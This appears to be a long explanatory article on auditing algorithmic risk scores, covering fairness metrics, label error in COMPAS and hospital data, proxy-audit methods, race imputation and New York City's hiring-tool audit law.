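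Correcting the processing mistake in ProPublica's data lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The mistake mainly affects the precision figures, which Northpointe relied on.

A gap in false positive rates can do harm even when it follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova calculated that if a flag leads to a longer sentence, the average difference between the groups among people with no new arrest is the extra time multiplied by that gap. If a flag added ten months, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve 2.1 months longer on average than White defendants with no new arrest. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explain only part of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high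 after she adjusted for those factors.

Closing the gap in error rates between Black and White defendants would also have drawbacks. If precision for Black defendants were held at 59%, the same as for White defendants, lowering their false positive rate to the White rate would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. Chouldechova also tried interpreting the scores differently by race to equalize error rates. Precision then rose to 69% for Black defendants and stayed at 59% for White defendants. A court that did this would release some Black defendants who were as likely to be arrested again as White defendants it detained.

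Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups the rule is meant to protect, and that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions. One weakness of the false positive rate is that it depends on who else is in the group. In the invented court example, if police arrested another 500 harmless members of group A and all of them got low scores, A's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%. The court would still wrongly flag the same 200 people, and 500 more people would have spent a night in a cell.

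False positive rates are worth publishing for a decision as serious as detention because they show which group is wrongly flagged at a higher rate, though not what caused the difference.

### What happens when the label is wrong

Calibration and three of the four metrics compare the score with the label. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that anyone who uses such metrics implicitly assumes that the label faithfully represents the target. Researchers often acknowledge that their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

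In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom go on to offend. In each group, a tool flags 200 people, 150 of whom offend. The tool treats the groups identically. But police arrest 50% of the offenders in group A and 80% of those in group B, and they arrest no innocent people.

| | Offences, both groups | Arrests, group A | Arrests, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 15% | 24% |
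| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 75% | 37.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 7.1% | 14.7% | 10.5% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An analyst with only the arrest data would conclude that the tool is much less reliable for group A and wrongly flags more of that group's members. A court might then raise the cut-off for A to correct an unfairness that did not exist, and would miss more of A's offenders as a result.

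An unfair tool can also look fair. Suppose 160 of the 200 flagged people in A offend but only 100 of the 200 in B. True precision is 80% in A and 50% in B. Police arrest 80 of the flagged people in each group, so precision measured on arrests is 40% in both. False positive rates measured on arrests are also similar, at 14% and 16%, although the true rates are 6% and 14%. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a related result from hiring. Researchers resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates, and the groups then appeared equal on the usual metrics. The researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

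The two exceptions in Kleinberg and his co-authors' theorem are less reassuring when the label is biased. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would be calibrated and make no errors in either group, but it would reproduce every bias in who gets arrested. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the example of police who are unfairly quick to decide that members of minorities have broken parole. A model can reproduce those decisions and still satisfy calibration or equal error rates. Similarly, the hospital score was calibrated on cost but underestimated how sick Black patients were.

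Label error affects some metrics more than others. It does not affect the selection rate, which is calculated without the label. In the table, it also leaves the false negative rate unchanged, because the offenders whom police arrest are a representative sample of all the offenders in their group. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) confirm in *The Fragility of Fairness* that this result holds if there are no false arrests and an offender's chance of arrest does not depend on the model's inputs. It fails if, for example, police watch people with long records more closely and the score also uses those records. Other kinds of error leave other metrics unaffected. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses one under which rules requiring equal selection rates or equal false positive rates still hold, but a rule requiring equal true positive rates (one minus the false negative rate) generally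 does not.

Fawkes and colleagues also calculated how far label error could move each metric on 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research. Selection rates were the most robust and precision the least. On one income dataset, if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing from the data, the true gap in error rates could be the maximum possible. This is a worst case that real errors would rarely produce.

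Equal selection rates are a robust metric in these results only because they leave out what the flagged people did or needed. A hospital that enrolled 3% of every group would satisfy the metric, even if one group was twice as ill as another.

### How much error would overturn a finding

Nobody knows what share of reoffenders in Broward County avoided arrest, so nobody can correct the COMPAS metrics exactly. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculate how much label error would change the conclusions. For simplicity, they assume that every arrest reflects a real offence and that the records catch every Black reoffender. The error, α, is the share of White defendants who reoffended without a new arrest. These hidden reoffenders could have high or low scores, so the method finds the most extreme results that either possibility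 allows.

They first asked what would happen if White defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants. For that to be true, α, the share of White defendants who reoffended without a new arrest, would have to be 12%, or about 294 of the 2,454 White defendants in ProPublica's table. ProPublica counted 1,488 White defendants without a new arrest, of whom COMPAS had flagged 349. Subtracting the 294 who reoffended would leave 1,194 who did not.

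- If all 294 had high scores, only 55 of the 349 flags were mistakes, and the true false positive rate was 5%.
- If all 294 had low scores, all 349 flags were mistakes, and the rate was 29%.

By the same reasoning, the White false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%. Neither range includes the corresponding rate for Black defendants (45% for false positives and 28% for false negatives), so both racial gaps would remain. Fogliato and colleagues found that most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders would make the disparities larger than recorded.

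This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates are just a by-product of unequal reoffending. That defence depends on the difference in arrests reflecting a real difference in crime. If the two groups reoffended equally often, the formula would no longer require their error rates to differ. But they would still differ, because COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and only 35% of White defendants.

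Northpointe's argument is also sensitive to label error. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration by race on the recorded arrests. It would fail if 7% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, whatever their risk scores. At 4%, it would fail for some distributions of those scores. Seven per cent of White defendants corresponds to about 15% of White reoffenders avoiding arrest, beyond whatever share of Black reoffenders does so.

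A second test compares the two races at each of the ten scores. Just 20 hidden reoffenders among more than 2,000 White defendants would be enough to change the result, but all 20 would need to have a score of 8, where the records already show the largest racial difference, and that is unlikely. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many hidden reoffenders could share a score, 30 were needed. The 7% result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the hidden reoffenders all having the same score.

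The researchers also examined data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2006. The state's sentencing commission had found that its own risk tool appeared to overestimate risk for White offenders, and a similar score that the researchers built appeared to do the same. Of the 31,607 White offenders in one analysis, 13,552 had a recorded reoffence. The score could have been calibrated by race if another 1,001 had reoffended undetected, which is only 6.9% of all White reoffenders, detected or not.

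The obvious correction for the commission to make is to lower White offenders' scores, which would widen the racial gap in who counts as high risk. If the records do miss those 1,001 people, this correction would bias a score that had been unbiased.

Errors of this size are plausible, since police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. But only a difference between the groups counts towards α, and the direction of that difference is uncertain. The assumption that more White offenders go undetected fits drug crime better than violent crime, where arrest records may miss more Black offenders. The researchers show how to drop the assumption that one group's records are complete. Their results establish that the COMPAS findings are fragile, but not the direction of any error.

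### When the metrics still help

An imperfect label can still support a fair comparison between groups. If police arrested half of the offenders in each group, and the tool's true precision was 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, its measured precision would be 40% and 25%. Both figures are too low, but they correctly show that the tool is less precise for the second group.

Mhasawade and colleagues state the condition more generally. Suppose the label is a consequence of the true outcome and, among people with the same true outcome, does not depend on group membership. If people with the same score have different average labels in the two groups, their average true outcomes must also differ. Failing a test on such a label is therefore good evidence of a real problem, but passing is weaker evidence that there is none, because a very noisy label can hide a real difference.

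*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) similarly recommends metrics based on error rates when the true outcome is available. Some medical labels come close to the true outcome. For example, a hospital that compares false negative rates for a lung-cancer model can learn which groups' cancers its cut-off misses more often, provided doctors are about equally likely to diagnose existing cancers in each group.

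Even a doubtful label can justify correcting a score when the label's likely error is in the same direction as the score's error. The general version of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, overrates Black men's relative risk of a new arrest or return to custody, and may overrate their relative risk of crime by even more. If so, lowering their scores would improve predictions of both the recorded outcome and crime. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a correction that improved predictions of arrests could make predictions of crime worse.

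## How an audit finds a bad proxy

To find out that a label is a poor measure of the target, an auditor needs a second source of information about the target. After the 2019 study of the hospital algorithm, two of its researchers joined four others to look for the same fault in scores used elsewhere, working with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, describe their method. At its centre are five steps:

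1. Write down the target.
2. Find out which recorded outcome the score predicts.
3. Obtain a second measure of the target that does not share the label's faults.
4. Compare that measure between groups among people with the same score.
5. Retrain the model on other labels and see who moves up or down.

The Playbook adds a stage before the audit, when an organisation lists every score it uses, and one afterwards, when it makes someone responsible for repeating the audit.

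### Writing down the target and finding the label

An auditor defines the target first because they will judge the score against it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest starting from the decision that the score informs. In their example, an auditor asks a health system's staff what their "risk engine" predicts, and the team leader says it predicts risk. The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. The auditor then asks how the team uses the scores and finds out that they help pick patients for extra care. The target is therefore health needs that extra care could reduce.

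After comparing the target with the label, someone who knows how the records are created can often guess which people the score will underrate. The table lists six health care tools that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

| Tool | Target | What it predicts or measures | Why the two may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management scores | Health needs and benefit from extra care | Total cost of care | Black patients get less spending for the same need |
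| Emergency Severity Index | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's view of urgency, and expected use of resources | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| 6-Clicks, used to plan where patients go after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
| Missed-appointment scores | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to attending |
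| Disease-onset scores | A new illness | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, hospital and insurance |
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade | Severity of arthritis in the knee | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

The last column explains why someone might expect bias, and an organisation would use such a list to decide which scores to test first. Obermeyer and colleagues rated the risk as high for all six, but they don't say how many scores they examined, so the table can't show how common the fault is. In their experience, scores designed to measure the wrong thing were far more common than scores that measured the right thing inaccurately for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, have the less common fault. They work poorly in Black patients,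 probably because the developers relied mainly on data from White patients.

US courts have long dealt with poor proxies in hiring. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for job applicants. The prison system wanted strong staff, but it used height and weight as a proxy instead of testing strength, and its rule discriminated against women.

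### Obtaining a second measure

A second measure helps only if its errors have a different cause from the label's errors. In the hypothetical hospital, each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in group A and $1,500 in group B. Suppose each condition also leads to four doctor's visits a year in A and three in B, and that doctors have diagnosed every condition in A but only seven out of eight in B.

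| Patients with a predicted cost of $6,000 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's visits | 12 | 12 |
| Diagnosed conditions | 3 | 3.5 |
| All conditions | 3 | 4 |

An auditor who counted visits would conclude that the score treats both groups alike, because visits understate illness in group B for the same reason costs do. An auditor who counted diagnoses would find the problem but estimate it at half its actual size.

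Few measures in a hospital's files are free of this fault. Even a blood test result exists only for patients who came in for the test. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking a score against several measures, as the 2019 study did with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure.

What the comparison shows also depends on whether the second measure is a consequence of the target or a cause of it. If it is an unbiased consequence, a gap between groups at equal scores is stronger evidence than no gap. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if it is a cause, the absence of a gap is the stronger evidence. Suppose the target is a stroke in the next year, the second measure is blood pressure, and group membership affects strokes only through blood pressure. If patients with equal scores have the same distribution of blood pressure in both groups, their stroke rates should also be the same.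 But a gap in blood pressure may not produce a gap in strokes, because all the readings may be too low to affect stroke risk.

Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 10,000 people and checked a model trained on a biased label against two unbiased measures, one noisier than the other. The gap was smaller with the noisier measure, so an auditor whose second measure is unbiased but noisy is likely to underestimate the problem.

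### Comparing groups and retraining

To compare the groups, the auditor sorts people into bins by score, such as tenths or hundredths, and calculates each group's average on the second measure within each bin, with a margin of error. If a programme admits the top 2%, the auditor can also test for a difference among just those patients. An organisation without records of race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, though such estimates are better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

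Equal scores are not always the most useful basis for comparison. A large academic medical centre that partnered with Obermeyer and colleagues was worried about how its emergency department decided whom to see first. Like nearly every emergency department in the United States, it used the Emergency Severity Index. Missed cases matter more than false alarms in this setting, because doctors can always decide after a quick first assessment that a patient can wait, but a delay can be fatal for someone with a critical condition.

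Emergency doctors and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then turned the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes that they could find in the records. The index was much better at catching these critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues do not report the size of the gap, but other auditors could copy the method. The people who make the decision defined the target without referring to the resources a patient was likely to use.

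If the auditor has the training data, they can finish by training the same kind of model to predict the second measure. At the hospital in the 2019 study, this nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Retraining shows who would gain or lose if the label changed, but not whether the new label is right.

Sometimes a better label requires collecting new data. Another partner wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar. The usual approach is to train a model on all patients, which in effect counts anyone without a blood test as healthy. The partner instead trained its model only on patients with a test result and applied it to everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to the highest-risk patients who had never had a test. In early results, these patients were disproportionately people of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.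 Patients who have had a test may differ from those who haven't, so the kits are needed to check whether the predictions hold for both groups.

If the owner can't find a label that reduces the bias enough, Obermeyer and colleagues advise suspending the score or abandoning it.

### What each level of access permits

Few auditors can complete all five steps, because the owners of scores seldom release everything an auditor needs. Outsiders who see only the outputs can document a difference between groups but have to guess at its cause. For example, research cited in the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that women were less likely to see ads for highly paid jobs. If outsiders can link scores to later records, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, they can also compare groups at equal scores, but only on the outcomes in those records.

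Auditors can sometimes get the model itself through a records request. Lighthouse Reports asked governments across Europe for the code, training data and model files behind scores like Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score. Only Rotterdam released a model file. It refused to release the training data but accidentally left real records in the code of some charts it sent.

With the model and these records, the reporters could run experiments. They made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared each person's two scores. They also learned that the label counted accidental rule-breaking as well as deliberate fraud. But the city withheld accuracy figures for each group, so the reporters could not tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms*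 (2023) points out that the public did not get a full picture until six years after the score was introduced.

Amsterdam let reporters test its welfare model without releasing personal data. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code, ran the reporters' tests on real applications, and returned only totals. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the city's first model had flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it. Reporters could not have calculated these rates in Rotterdam. However, they had to trust Amsterdam's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The rates also depend on staff judgements about which applications needed investigating, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

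The researchers in the 2019 hospital study had the inputs, label and later health outcomes together, so they could complete all five steps.

### Testing for an outcome the score must not predict

An auditor may have no trustworthy measure of the target but still be able to name something the score should not be predicting. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for such cases. The auditor chooses one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades for a law-school admissions score, and a forbidden one, such as race. The score passes if there is strong evidence that it predicts the forbidden outcome less well than the acceptable ones. The procedure is as follows:

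1. Set aside some records and use them to turn the score s into a probability for each outcome. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits the curve P = 1/(1 + exp(As + B)), with separate values of A and B for each outcome.
2. On other records, calculate the loss for each person and outcome. The main measure is log loss, −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. A prediction of 80% has a loss of 0.22 if the outcome occurs and 1.61 if it does not.
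3. If there is one acceptable outcome, subtract its loss from the forbidden outcome's loss for each person. Rank these differences by size, ignoring their signs, then add the ranks of the positive differences and subtract those of the negative ones. A high total favours a pass.
4. If there are several acceptable outcomes, rank all the losses for each person from lowest to highest, and average the forbidden outcome's rank over everyone. Then shuffle the losses within each person many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce an average rank at least as high as the real one.

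The auditor assumes that a score fails and passes it only if the p-value is low enough. When an auditor tests several scores or several forbidden outcomes, Coston applies a stricter threshold so that the extra tests do not make a score more likely to pass by chance.

Coston applied the test to models that used law-school applicants' admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Coston also applied it to COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome.

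| Score | Forbidden outcome | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, ordinary model | Gender | about 0 | Pass |
| Law school, ordinary model | Race (White or not) | about 1 | Fail |
| Law school, trained to remove race | Race (White or not) | about 1 | Fail |
| Law school, trained to remove gender | Gender | about 0 | Pass |
| COMPAS | Being under 25 | about 1 | Fail |
| COMPAS | Race (Black or not) | 0.0255 | Narrow fail |

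Of the four outcomes, the ordinary law-school model predicted gender worst for 46% of applicants and race best for 91%.

The training meant to remove race used a second model to predict each applicant's race from the information the admissions model was using, and trained the admissions model to make that prediction difficult. This cut the correlation between score and race from 0.39 to 0.10, which was lower than the score's correlation with any of the acceptable outcomes. The model still failed the audit, although it would have passed without Platt scaling. Coston's explanation is that this calibration recovers information about race that the raw predictions still contain.

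Coston tested whether the COMPAS score measures any risk beyond youth, not whether courts may consider age. The score's AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25. The result for race narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.025. That threshold was half the usual 0.05 because Coston ran two tests on COMPAS, and the score would have passed if race had been the only one.

### What a fail or a pass means

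A score can fail the test because it predicts the forbidden outcome too well, or because there are too few records to show that it doesn't. Coston's procedure limits the chance of a false pass to 5% but doesn't limit the chance of a false fail, so Coston calls a failed test inconclusive.

Differences in base rates can also distort the comparison, and Platt scaling, which is meant to prevent this, does so only partly. Suppose a score consists of random numbers. After Platt scaling, it gives everyone a probability close to the base rate. The average log loss is then 0.69 for an outcome that half of people have, but 0.25 for one that 93% have, because a prediction of 93% is usually close to the truth. In the law-school data, 93% of applicants were White, so even random numbers would appear to predict race better than they predict first-year grades.

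One of Coston's additional tests fits this explanation. The ordinary law-school model also failed when the forbidden outcome was a family income in the top category, even though its AUC for that outcome was 0.54, barely better than chance. Its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, which is about the share of applicants outside the top category.

The ordinary model's failure on race is still worrying, because its AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for the grades it was trained to predict. The failure of the model trained to remove race is much weaker evidence, since base rates alone might have caused it.

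Base rates also seem to explain most of the COMPAS result for age. Coston's figures imply that about 21% of the defendants were under 25, while about 45% had a new arrest. Guessing the base rate for every defendant would give a log loss of 0.514 for being under 25 and 0.688 for re-arrest, a gap of 0.17. The gap for COMPAS was 0.14. COMPAS therefore improved on that guess slightly more for re-arrest than for youth, but not by enough to overcome the difference in base rates. Auditors could reduce this problem by comparing how much a score improves on the base-rate guess for each outcome.

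When a score fails a test, Coston advises first collecting more records. If it keeps failing, Coston advises reconsidering the choice of label and asking whether the task suits prediction at all. Adjusting the model until it passes would be a mistake, because with enough attempts it will eventually pass by luck.

Passing the audit does not show that the label is a good proxy, because the auditor decided in advance which outcomes were acceptable. A score could predict re-arrest far better than it predicts race or age, and re-arrest could still be a poor measure of crime. The audit also tests only for the forbidden outcomes someone thought to list. A score that passes for race and gender may still be predicting which families use public services.

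### A wider checklist

Coston's test covers only discriminant validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) outlines a broader set of questions for an agency considering a risk score. Coston and colleagues criticise yes-or-no ethics checklists, which tend to assume that the agency will go ahead once it has ticked every box. Their questions are open-ended and include whether a predictive model is suitable at all. The table summarises the main ones, with the answers they imagine a child-protection office giving.

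| Subject | Question | Imagined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What are staff deciding, and what counts as success? | Whether to investigate a report. Turning one away is a success if the child is not at risk. |
| Target | What would you ask an oracle that knew the future? | Will this child suffer harm or neglect in the next year? |
| Label | How do the recorded outcomes differ from that, and for whom? | A new report can occur without harm, and is more likely for poor families and families of colour. Removal is known only if the office investigates. |
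| Inputs | What evidence connects each input to the target? | Past neglect may signal future neglect. Regular care from a grandmother may protect a child. |
| Population | How do the people in the records differ from those the score will rank? | Teachers and sports coaches had to start reporting in mid-2019, so newer reports include some that nobody would have made before. |
| Benefit | What would the model add? | A summary of records that staff have no time to read in full. |

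The oracle question is especially useful because the agency has to describe the target before anyone looks at what data is on file. If the hospital had asked it in 2013, few doctors would have said they wanted to know next year's bills.

Asking about the population can reveal faults that a better label would not fix. Coston and colleagues cite a study of police stops in New York, which found that a model's error rates could be equal across groups among the people police had stopped but differ substantially across groups among the city's residents as a whole. An auditor can miss such differences by checking a score only against the records of people officials had already selected.

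Coston and colleagues argue that to be justified, a score must be not only valid but also reliable, giving stable results over time and between users, and must fit the values of the people it affects. They had not yet tested their questions with agencies, and an agency could answer all of them sincerely and still be wrong about its records. They suggest that an independent board could review the answers, as ethics boards review research on people, but expect that reviewers might reach different conclusions.

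## What audits cannot show

An auditor needs a second record of the target to check a label, but for some targets nobody keeps one. A benefit agency that wants to check a fraud score, for example, usually has only its own findings of fraud.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, and its inspectors have caught 20 people cheating in group A and 40 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
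|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught | 20 | 40 |
| All cheats, if inspectors catch half in both groups | 40 | 80 |
| All cheats, if inspectors catch a quarter in A and half in B | 80 | 80 |

A score that rates group B as twice the risk is correct in the second row and wrong in the third. The agency's files would look the same in both cases, so no one can tell from them which row is true. Even if the agency inspected people at random, its inspectors would miss some cheating and mistake some honest errors for fraud, perhaps more often in one group.

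Outside evidence of benefit fraud is harder to find than evidence of drug use was in Oakland, because few people would admit to fraud in a survey. An auditor could calculate how many hidden cases it would take to overturn a finding, as researchers did for COMPAS, but could not tell whether those cases exist.

In child protection, audits show the least about families the agency never investigated. According to *Better Together?*, most children whom agencies confirm as maltreatment victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated. An auditor who counts every uninvestigated child as safe may therefore treat a low score as correct when the child was already in danger.

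### Guessing people's race

An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, but many health organisations have poor records of race. A common remedy in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines a census list of surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, *De-Biasing the Bias*, 2024).

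An invented example with two groups shows the calculation. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, so the odds are 40 to 60. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans but only one in 50,000 White Americans. The address is five times as likely for a Black person, so the odds become 200 to 60, a 77% chance that this person is Black. (The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname has nothing to do with where they live.)

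The auditor then counts this person as 0.77 of a Black patient and 0.23 of a White one. To estimate the false negative rate for Black patients, the auditor adds up the fractions counted as Black for the ill patients the score missed, and divides by the sum of those fractions for all ill patients.

The guesses are good for large groups, with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people. The AUC is only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

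Even small errors in guessing patients' group membership leave a range of possible results. Suppose a score missed 400 of 1,000 patients who had an illness. If the guesses put a group's share at 30% of both the missed and the detected patients, the group's estimated false negative rate is 40%. But the true rate would be higher if the group's share were actually a little larger among the missed patients and a little smaller among the detected ones, and lower if the reverse were true.

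| Group's estimated share of patients | Possible error in that share | Possible false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 points either way | 35% to 45% |
| 30% | 5 points either way | 32% to 48% |
| 1% | 1 point either way | 0% to 100% |

For the smallest group, a one-point error makes the audit useless. More patients would not narrow these ranges, because extra data reduces only sampling error.

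The width of the range depends on whether errors in guessing race are related to errors in the score. Wastvedt and colleagues tested this by comparing false positive rates in four racial and ethnic groups, using an osteoporosis score they rebuilt from the records of women in Medicare. They still found some differences between groups when the guessed shares were off by a fifth, assuming the two kinds of error were unrelated. The ranges for all four groups overlapped when they assumed the errors were as closely related as possible. They consider an error of a fifth extremely high, and the distortion was small at the error rate they measured for an improved version of the method.

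They also think the errors are probably unrelated for osteoporosis, since there is no obvious link between bone disease and having a surname that is unusual for one's group. That assumption would be harder to defend for a score trained on the cost of care. The method is most likely to misclassify a Black patient as White if the patient lives in a mostly White neighbourhood, where clinics may also be easier to reach. The patient's address could then affect both the guessed race and the label, so the auditor could overestimate or underestimate the racial gap.

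### What staff do with the score

Suppose a score flags 100 families in each of two groups and is equally accurate for both. If staff overrule 10 flags in one group and 40 in the other, they will investigate 90 families in the first and 60 in the second. An audit of the scores alone would not show this difference.

In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers observed nearly the opposite of automation bias, the tendency of staff to defer to a computer. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that staff may approve a computer's recommendation because they lack the time or skill to question it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which the county's caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports about children. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1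 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams were meant to discuss the report before looking at the score.

When the score agreed with their view, the caseworkers accepted it without question. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, because they had to choose between investigating and closing the report, and a 12 gave no clear reason to do either. One called 12 "a very neutral number for me". Their screens showed the predicted removal rate at each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. They could have used those rates to agree on a cut-off, but the transcripts contain no sign that they did.

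When the score differed from the caseworkers' judgment, they usually explained the difference away by saying that the score put too much weight on a family's history or on alcohol, or missed the family's present circumstances. One team closed a report with a score of 19 partly because the earlier concerns "are from the past". Some of these objections were sound, because the score used nothing from the new report. One caseworker, discussing a child hurt in a fight with their mother, guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had no record. But the caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them.

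In the recorded meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards investigating the family. They found no significant relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). An audit of the scores would therefore have revealed very little about which families the county chose to investigate in these meetings. Staff elsewhere may behave differently, because the tool was new, some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training material, and everyone knew about the recording.

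In Northampton County, by contrast, Baron and colleagues found that supervisors who saw the score acted on it for the highest-risk children. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior workers at one child-abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even after adjusting for the score and other case details. An auditor therefore has to examine decisions as well as scores, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did in Allegheny.

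### Who chose the objective

An audit can show that a score serves its stated aim better for some groups than for others, but not what the aim should be. For example, an auditor could test whether the UK's liver-transplant score predicts survival equally well for younger and older patients. The health service would still have to decide whether the score should count five years of life or fifteen.

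Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that some audits are misleading. They describe a process they call "bias laundering", which needs no bad intent. In this process, an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, its engineers turn that choice into a technical target, and an audit then gives the result an authority that the original choice did not justify.

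Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to establish who selected the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the chosen proxy represents the underlying goal. Auditors should also report who controls the data and the model, and whether a public body could drop its supplier without losing essential services. They should ask who receives the benefits and who bears the errors, since a score that saves an agency money may leave claimants with more delays, paperwork and appeals. They should also check whether the people affected can get a wrong decision corrected. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these checks to existing assessments instead of creating a new regulator.

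Their main example is the 2019 hospital study. They repeat the common misreading of its 46.5% figure, but their argument does not depend on it.

A natural objection is that auditors have no mandate to settle policy, since they are unelected and often paid by the organisation they audit. On this view, if a hospital wants to save money, its board or the legislature should decide whether that is acceptable, and an auditor who rejects the aim is replacing one set of values with another.

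The reply is right about who should decide, but most of what Ragnedda and Ruiu ask for is description. An auditor can report that a team chose cost because the figures were on file, and that nobody considered an alternative, without judging what the hospital's objective should be. The board would then at least know that it had a choice. Ragnedda and Ruiu go further in proposing that affected communities influence the objective before a system goes into use. An auditor can't give anyone that power, so it would have to come from a law or the institution itself.

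### What New York City makes employers calculate

A law that requires an audit also determines which questions the auditor must answer. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Since the city began enforcing the law in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

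The auditor has to calculate what share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two the tool selects. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8, which is the limit under the four-fifths rule.

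If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure may not reflect how employers use the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are nine men and one woman. The impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer who interviews the top ten will interview only one woman.

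The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an auditor to combine records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different jobs, and to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers do not have to change anything because of the results, though other discrimination laws still apply. None of the required calculations tests whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.

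The guidance also forbids auditors to guess anyone's race or sex, so the calculation leaves out people who do not state theirs. The employer only has to publish how many there were. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 200 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 600 applicants did not state their race, and the tool recommends 300 of them. If those 600 are 300 White applicants, 190 of them recommended, and 300 Black applicants, 110 of them recommended, the true rates are 58% for White applicants and 40% for Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide violations of the four-fifths rule in this way.

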